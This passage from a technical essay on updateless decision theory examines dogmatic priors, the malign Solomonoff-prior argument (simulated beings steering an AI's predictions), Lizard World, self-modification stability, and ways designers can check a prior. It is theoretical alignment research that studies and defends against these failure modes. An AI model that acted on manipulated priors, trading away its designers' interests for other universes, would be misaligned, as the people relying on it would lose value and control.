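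The cap applies to each program separately. Sixty-five different 10-bit programs that each give a reward of 4 for answering 0 would add $65 \cdot 4/1{,}024 \approx 0.254$ to the value of "always 0", which is just enough to change the choice. Other programs might reward answering 1, but the two groups won't necessarily cancel out.

### When evidence removes the program

Suppose P1 and P2 show the agent a red light, while P4 shows it a green light but bases the reward on what the agent's policy would answer to red. An updateful agent that sees red can rule out P4, as well as P3, which never runs the agent. P1 and P2 now have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If the agent knows that P2's two calls agree, it values answering 0 at 2/3 and answering 1 at 4/3, so it answers 1 however large $R$ is.

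For a UDT agent, the answer to red still determines the reward P4 gives. If $k$ is 10 and $R$ is 300, answering 0 to red is worth about 0.79 and answering 1 is worth 0.75, so the agent answers 0. Whenever it is in P2, it gets 4 less reward as a result. More evidence that it is not in P4 would not change its answer.

The problem arises because P4, like Omega in counterfactual mugging, rewards the answer to an observation that it doesn't show. If P4 instead rewarded the answer to green, the agent could answer 0 to green and 1 to red.

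Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use a variant of the mugging to show when a UDT agent follows the evidence. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. After heads, Omega asks for \$10. After tails, it pays \$100 if it predicts that the agent would have given up the \$10. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the agent should pay when its estimated probability of heads is below 10/11. Ten practice tosses that all land heads raise the estimate to 11/12, so it should refuse. If Omega instead averages over all the practice results the agent could have seen, the agent should pay even after a hundred heads in a row, because paying then raises its chance of a reward in all the other cases.

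An agent that answers 0 because of P4 makes no mistake if its designer wants P4's reward to count. If the weights instead express uncertainty about which program is the real world, the agent gives up real rewards for a world it knows is not its own. Most critics of updatelessness have this second interpretation in mind.

### Priors that enforce an arbitrary policy

A program's length depends on the programming language, meaning the universal computer that runs it. For pure prediction, changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

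Their "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow any computable policy $\pi$, such as doing nothing. Let $\xi$ be the average of all environments under some universal prior. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves just as $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. The new prior corresponds to the average

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$$

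where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The prior is still universal, because every environment has some weight. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, both parts predict the same observations, so their probabilities stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so departing from $\pi$ is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the agent obeys $\pi$ whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

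AIXI is updateful, but updating doesn't help here, because the agent could find evidence against $\nu$ only by taking an action it expects to be punished for. Leike and Hutter mention extra exploration as a remedy, since a single unpunished departure would rule out $\nu$. That would also remove the threat for a UDT agent, unless the punishing program, like P4, also checked how the agent would respond to observations the program never shows it.

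Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior", under which all policies do equally well for an agent that lives for $m$ steps. The first $m$ bits of each program determine which of the agent's actions to reverse. If $m$ is 1, half of the weight belongs to programs that swap 0 and 1, and the other half to otherwise identical programs that don't, so the agent's action makes no difference on average. They admit that this prior is unnatural, since the language then has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer.

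The dogmatic prior is just as contrived. In an ordinary programming language, the rule "no reward after any departure from $\pi$" might take 100 extra bits. A world with the rule would then have about $2^{-100}$ times the weight of the same world without it, and the agent could almost always ignore the rule. The theorem shows that a prior can be universal and still be terrible, so the designer has to defend the choice of language on grounds other than universality. Leike and Hutter write that there is no answer in sight to the question of which machine to use.

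### Worlds whose inhabitants try to influence the prior

In 2016 Christiano argued that even a universal prior in an ordinary language is "malign", because some of its programs contain beings who want to influence it. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out the argument in detail. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a situation in which this could matter. People want to know what someone in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year, and they use the universal prior to predict it in advance. The argument has four steps:

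1. The prior penalizes programs for their length but not for their running time, so a short program can simulate a whole universe for as long as it likes.
2. Some simple universes produce intelligent inhabitants with goals of their own.
3. The inhabitants work out that a program which runs their universe and reads the data at a certain place has weight in the prior. Whatever they put in that place affects predictions made elsewhere.
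4. They simulate civilizations that use the prior, and reproduce those civilizations' data correctly so that their own program stays in the running. When an important decision comes up, they output whatever prediction suits them.

Xu guesses that it would take about 16 bytes to specify the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a rule for reading one cell, and considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range for such universes. The observations leading up to an important decision based on the prior might contain a million bytes of information. Any program that predicts them would then be long, and specifying a universe with inhabitants would add little to its length.

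The inhabitants also have an advantage over an honest program because they can concentrate on the predictions that matter to them. Xu supposes that they care about only one in a million to one in a billion versions of the prior, and about only one in a thousand decisions. This would multiply their influence on those decisions by a factor of $10^9$ to $10^{12}$, equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits. Nobody has measured these quantities.

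A UDT agent with a reward over programs can be influenced more directly. The inhabitants of another program can produce something it values, such as gliders, on the condition that its policy suits them. They don't have to imitate its observations, because it never discards their program. P4 could be a universe of this sort. The agent would be making a trade, without being deceived about where it was, and the designers would use resources in their own world to provide what it values. The inhabitants would still have to find out the agent's policy, which might take more computing power than they have.

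### Objections to the malign-prior argument

Some objections have fairly good answers. One is that inhabitants with different goals might cancel out each other's influence. But prior weight falls so steeply with program length that the simplest universe whose inhabitants want to influence the agent could outweigh the rest. If a hundred universes had equal weight, the inhabitants of each could interfere in a random 1% of cases and leave the others alone. Another objection is that a program that predicts honestly and then cheats must be longer than one that only predicts honestly. But the inhabitants come up with the plan to cheat themselves, so it doesn't have to be written into the program and adds nothing to its length.

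The computation required is a more serious difficulty. Running time doesn't affect a program's weight in the prior, but it matters to the inhabitants, because they could use the same resources for things they value directly. Xu replies that the amount of computation needed is roughly fixed while the number of universes they might influence is large, and that some universes have far more computing power than others. This reply is weaker if the outcome depends on precise historical details, since the inhabitants would then need a very exact simulation.

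*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a related doubt. The argument requires people with enough computing power to use the prior, and inhabitants of programs in the prior who can understand it well enough to control it without all the computation needed to run it. A commenter replied that such differences in required computation are common, because algorithms for the same problem vary greatly in efficiency.

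Another concern in the post is self-reference. To predict the prior's output, the inhabitants have to model programs that include their own universe, where their models contain further models. Each level has to be cruder than the one above it, and the small errors might add up to a completely different answer. The commenter pointed out that some chess programs play well even though they treat the opponent's later moves as random. Reflective oracles would also let the prior refer to itself consistently.

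Another participant doubted that an oracle could carry a message. A universe that receives a prediction about itself can do the opposite, as with the contrary program described earlier, and the only consistent prediction may then be noise. The commenter answered that if only two of $2^{100}$ possible actions were consistent with being predicted, the oracle would still convey 99 bits. Neither had a formal model, so the disagreement remains open.

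Exact universal prediction is uncomputable, so the argument may not apply directly to real machines. A comment on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* suggests studying a computable substitute that gives equal weight to all programs of some fixed length that finish within a time limit. This substitute keeps the main guarantees. For example, the extra mistakes it makes compared with any efficient predictor in the class are limited by the length of that predictor's shortest description. Whether programs containing the inhabitants can finish within the time limit is then a well-defined mathematical question.

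That post's author had earlier held that the argument didn't describe an attack, because if sound reasoning leads the prior to give weight to being in a simulation, people should take that possibility seriously too. The author has since moved partway towards Christiano's position.

A review of Xu's post argues that the danger applies to any powerful agent whose hypotheses refer directly to its own observations, whether or not it uses the universal prior. A hypothesis in which simulators write the agent's observations in some easily located place needs much shorter bridge rules than one based on physics alone, so it gains weight. The review concludes that a robust defence probably means abandoning agents of this kind, which is one of the aims of Kosoy's physicalism. Abandoning them would remove the simulators' advantage in imitating the agent's surroundings, but a UDT agent could still accept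 what the simulators offer for its cooperation if its reward counted what happens in their universe.

Researchers have also suggested changing the prior. The speed prior penalizes programs for running time, which gives less weight to universes that need billions of years to produce intelligent life. This penalty may not be enough, because a fast program can still contain a search that spends its time on other goals. Xu suggests letting precise historical data determine the version of the prior, so that outsiders can't easily predict which version people will use. In *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, Kosoy imagines an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses. To build one, researchers would need to know which simple laws produce intelligent life and what such life tends to want, and she expects this to be very difficult in practice.

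### Lizard World

Demski, in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, argues that a broad prior causes trouble even if nobody is trying to manipulate it. For example, a prior might give equal probability to Earth and to Lizard World, whose inhabitants admire updateful reasoning and reward any agent whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings. If the mugging involves payments of \$100 and \$10,000, a policy of paying has an expected value of \$4,950 on Earth. If the lizards offer more than that, a UDT agent on Earth refuses to pay. If Lizard World had a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, an offer above \$4,945,050 would have the same effect.

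No-mega, the being that rewards agents for refusing Omega, poses the same problem. Demski argues more generally that when people say UDT pays in counterfactual mugging, they assume the agent's prior matches the description of the puzzle and contains nothing else of importance. A real agent needs a broad prior because it has to learn what situation it is in. But such a prior contains lizards of every kind, and their rewards can stop a UDT agent from acting on what it has learned.

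A repeated mugging on a single coin shows the same conflict. Omega tosses the coin once, it lands tails, and Omega returns every week to ask for another \$100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have paid \$10,000 for every week in which the agent would have given up the money. Since the weekly amounts add up, the reason to pay is as good in the hundredth week as in the first, and a UDT agent pays forever. If Omega used a digit of a mathematical constant instead of the coin, the agent would keep paying for the sake of a logically impossible world.

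### Open-minded UDT

Demski considers two ways to make updatelessness compatible with learning. One is a condition called Learning-UDT. Let $P_n$ be the agent's prior after updating on its first $n$ observations. Learning-UDT requires that, for every $n$, the agent eventually makes only the decisions that UDT would recommend with $P_n$ as the prior. This restricts the prior, because $P_0$ and every later $P_n$ must eventually agree on what to do. Nobody knows whether a prior can meet this condition and still be rich enough to learn about problems like counterfactual mugging.

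The other condition, Eventual Learning, changes the decision rule. At time $t$ the agent applies UDT with the prior $P_{n(t)}$, where $n(t)$ never decreases and grows without limit. For example, an agent might always act on the beliefs it had 52 weeks ago. In the mugging with a single coin, this agent would pay for 52 weeks, lose \$5,200, and then stop. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the agent would keep paying, because its year-old beliefs would always give the new coin a 50% chance of heads. It would also stop caring about the lizards a year after it had conclusive evidence of being on Earth. Demski doesn't endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality and uses it mainly to show what UDT lacks.

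Another proposal is to treat the prior as a bargain between hypotheses. Demski illustrates it with an agent that starts with \$500 and meets Omega five times, with every meeting depending on the same coin flip. The agent maximizes the product of its final wealth after heads and its final wealth after tails, as in a standard bargaining solution from game theory.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
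|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | \$500 | \$500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | \$10,500 | \$400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | \$20,500 | \$300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | \$30,500 | \$200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | \$40,500 | \$100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | \$50,500 | \$0 | 0 |

It pays twice and then refuses, while an agent that maximized its average wealth would pay all five times. This kind of bargaining could also limit how much Lizard World can demand. Demski concedes that the proposal is vague and that the hypothesis that loses money has no obvious reason to bargain, because it gets nothing in return.

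Defenders of UDT can reply that the agent departs from the locally best action only when its prior gives it a good reason. Demski answers that a reason based on the prior is good only if the prior is good. Suppose designers know exactly what people value and want to give an AI the human prior, but have only narrowed it down to two candidates. If one of the candidates would lead to disaster, the designers would want the AI to find out which is correct and act on it, rather than keep compromising between the two forever. The example is a strong case for updating about which prior to use, but it doesn't show where uncertainty about the prior ends and ordinary uncertainty about the world begins.

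### How early to stop updating

Wyeth made a related objection in 2025 from the designers' point of view. A UDT agent with a universal prior ignores the many things its designers already know about their universe, and in effect gives up some value there for the sake of universes they know are not theirs. If the agent were weak, this loss would hold it back. If it were powerful enough to succeed despite the loss, Wyeth would call the result a failure of alignment, because people would be worse off due to bargains they never wanted. In the example with red and green lights, designers who know that they live in P2 lose 4 because of P4.

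Wyeth accepts that a capable agent would want to stop updating, but only for future decisions, and sees no strong reason for it to undo what it has already learned. Wyeth therefore wants agents to update at least until they know as much as their designers. Until then, designers could prevent them from rewriting themselves, or give them a prior that makes them cautious about doing so.

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* adds that some versions of UDT also do not update on mathematics, so an agent could follow a foolish strategy forever because of an early mistake about a theorem. The post's preferred alternative is an evidential reasoner that uses everything it currently knows to choose a policy for the future. But such an agent might commit to a policy in its first moments, when it knows almost nothing, which would bring back the problem it was meant to avoid.

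Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness, treats it as a matter of degree. An agent can update on everything, on nothing, or on only some kinds of information, with endless variations in between. Updating on more lets the agent use what it learns but gives up some of the benefits of commitment. In the game of chicken, a driver who waits to see what the opponent does can always avoid a crash, but an opponent who knows this will never swerve. A driver who commits early to going straight may win, or may crash into an opponent who has made the same commitment. Soto thinks no rule determines what an agent should update on for every prior.

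Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has to avoid information, since it can respond to what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but pointed out that the earlier self still has to decide in advance which information should affect which actions, and may decide badly. Soto's reply seems right, since the P4 agent sees the red light but still answers 0 because of its prior.

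Dai brought up a test that counts against updating. An agent passes if it would keep its decision theory when it could adopt any other. An updateful agent that expected to meet Omega would fail. Wyeth doesn't dispute this, but argues that designers needn't care whether an agent passes the test when it starts from complete ignorance.

In December 2025, Kosoy commented on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn. She compared this to a world with irreversible traps, where an agent has to rely on its prior to avoid the traps and so can't discover every opportunity. She would have the agent stay updateless about physics and learn about logic. By itself, this division would stop the agent from paying forever over a digit of a constant, but it would leave Lizard World at full weight if the lizards' world had different physics. Kosoy believes that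 her condition for good learning implies something like Eventual Learning, but she hasn't proved it yet.

Others in the discussion of Soto's views also wanted an agent to update on calculations but not on observations, so that thinking harder would never put it at a disadvantage. Soto doubted that calculations and observations can be separated cleanly. He also worried that agents that ignored some mathematical facts could exploit agents that took them into account.

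### Whether an agent would keep its design

Demski and colleagues study Dai's kind of test mathematically. They say a design "tiles" if an agent with that design has no reason to change it. Their results, which they describe as sketches, cover both versions of UDT.

If rewards depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, then for UDT1.1 no self-modification is provably strictly better than leaving the design alone. A policy of rewiring oneself to answer 1 tomorrow earns exactly as much as a policy of answering 1 tomorrow, and the same is true of every other self-modification. Demski and colleagues find this proof unsatisfying, because an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never has to trust a decision it hasn't made yet.

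UDT1 chooses its response to each observation separately, so it has to trust that its other choices will coordinate with the current one, and it can have good reason not to. In one example, an agent chooses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, hears that this is its second turn, and chooses again. Two greens earn \$10, two reds earn \$5, and a mixture earns nothing. If the agent thinks its other choice is red with probability $q$, red is worth $5q$ and green is worth $10(1 - q)$, so it picks red whenever $q$ is above 2/3. This agent would gain by turning itself into a UDT1.1 agent. One of the theorems therefore assumes that such coordination failures never occur, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

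A further theorem requires the agent to know only that its later choices will follow the UDT1 rule, not what they will be. But it limits each self-modification to a single answer and assumes that no self-modification can trigger another. It also assumes that the agent values a choice it hasn't yet worked out at least as highly as the best option it could name. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

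All these theorems use the agent's own prior to evaluate a change to the agent. A UDT1.1 agent with P4 in its prior answers 0 and sees no reason to become an agent that answers 1. A stable agent therefore keeps its prior even if it is a bad one, which makes it more important for the designer to check the prior before the agent starts.

### Checking a prior

A designer can start with the margin between the best and second-best policies. If rewards lie between 0 and $M$ and the programs that the designer hasn't examined have a total weight of $W$, those programs can change the difference between two policies by at most $WM$. In the three-program example, the margin is 0.25 and $M$ is 4, so unexamined programs can't change the choice if $W$ is below 1/16. P1, P2 and P3 have a combined weight of only 1/2, so without the stipulation that all other programs give zero reward, the designer would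 have to examine many more of them before trusting the answer. No algorithm can do this for every program, because no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

For the programs that the designer can analyse, the designer can change the agent's answer to one observation at a time and look for effects in programs that never show that observation. A program fails this check if it has such an effect, as P4 does. If no program fails, a UDT agent and an updateful one will choose alike, and the dispute over when to stop updating has no practical importance. If some programs fail, the designer can condition the prior on a little more of what people already know, recompute the best policy, and repeat. The agent's answer to red changes from 0 to 1 as soon as the prior takes the red light into account, so the starting date matters and the designer has to choose it deliberately.

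A designer who uses a computable substitute for the universal prior can raise the limit on programs' running time step by step. If the best policy changes only once programs have time to simulate entire universes, the inhabitants of those universes may be responsible for the change. To look for dogmatic priors, the designer can remove the programs that differ from simpler ones only after the agent departs from its current policy. If removing them greatly changes the value of departing, the agent has been following its policy because of a threat it could never test while doing so.

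Finally, the designer can translate the programs into another language and recompute their weights. In the three-program example, a small change in program length would change the agent's choice. If P2 took 4 bits instead of 3, its weight would fall to 1/16 and the two policies would tie at 0.5. If it took 5 bits, the agent would answer 0.
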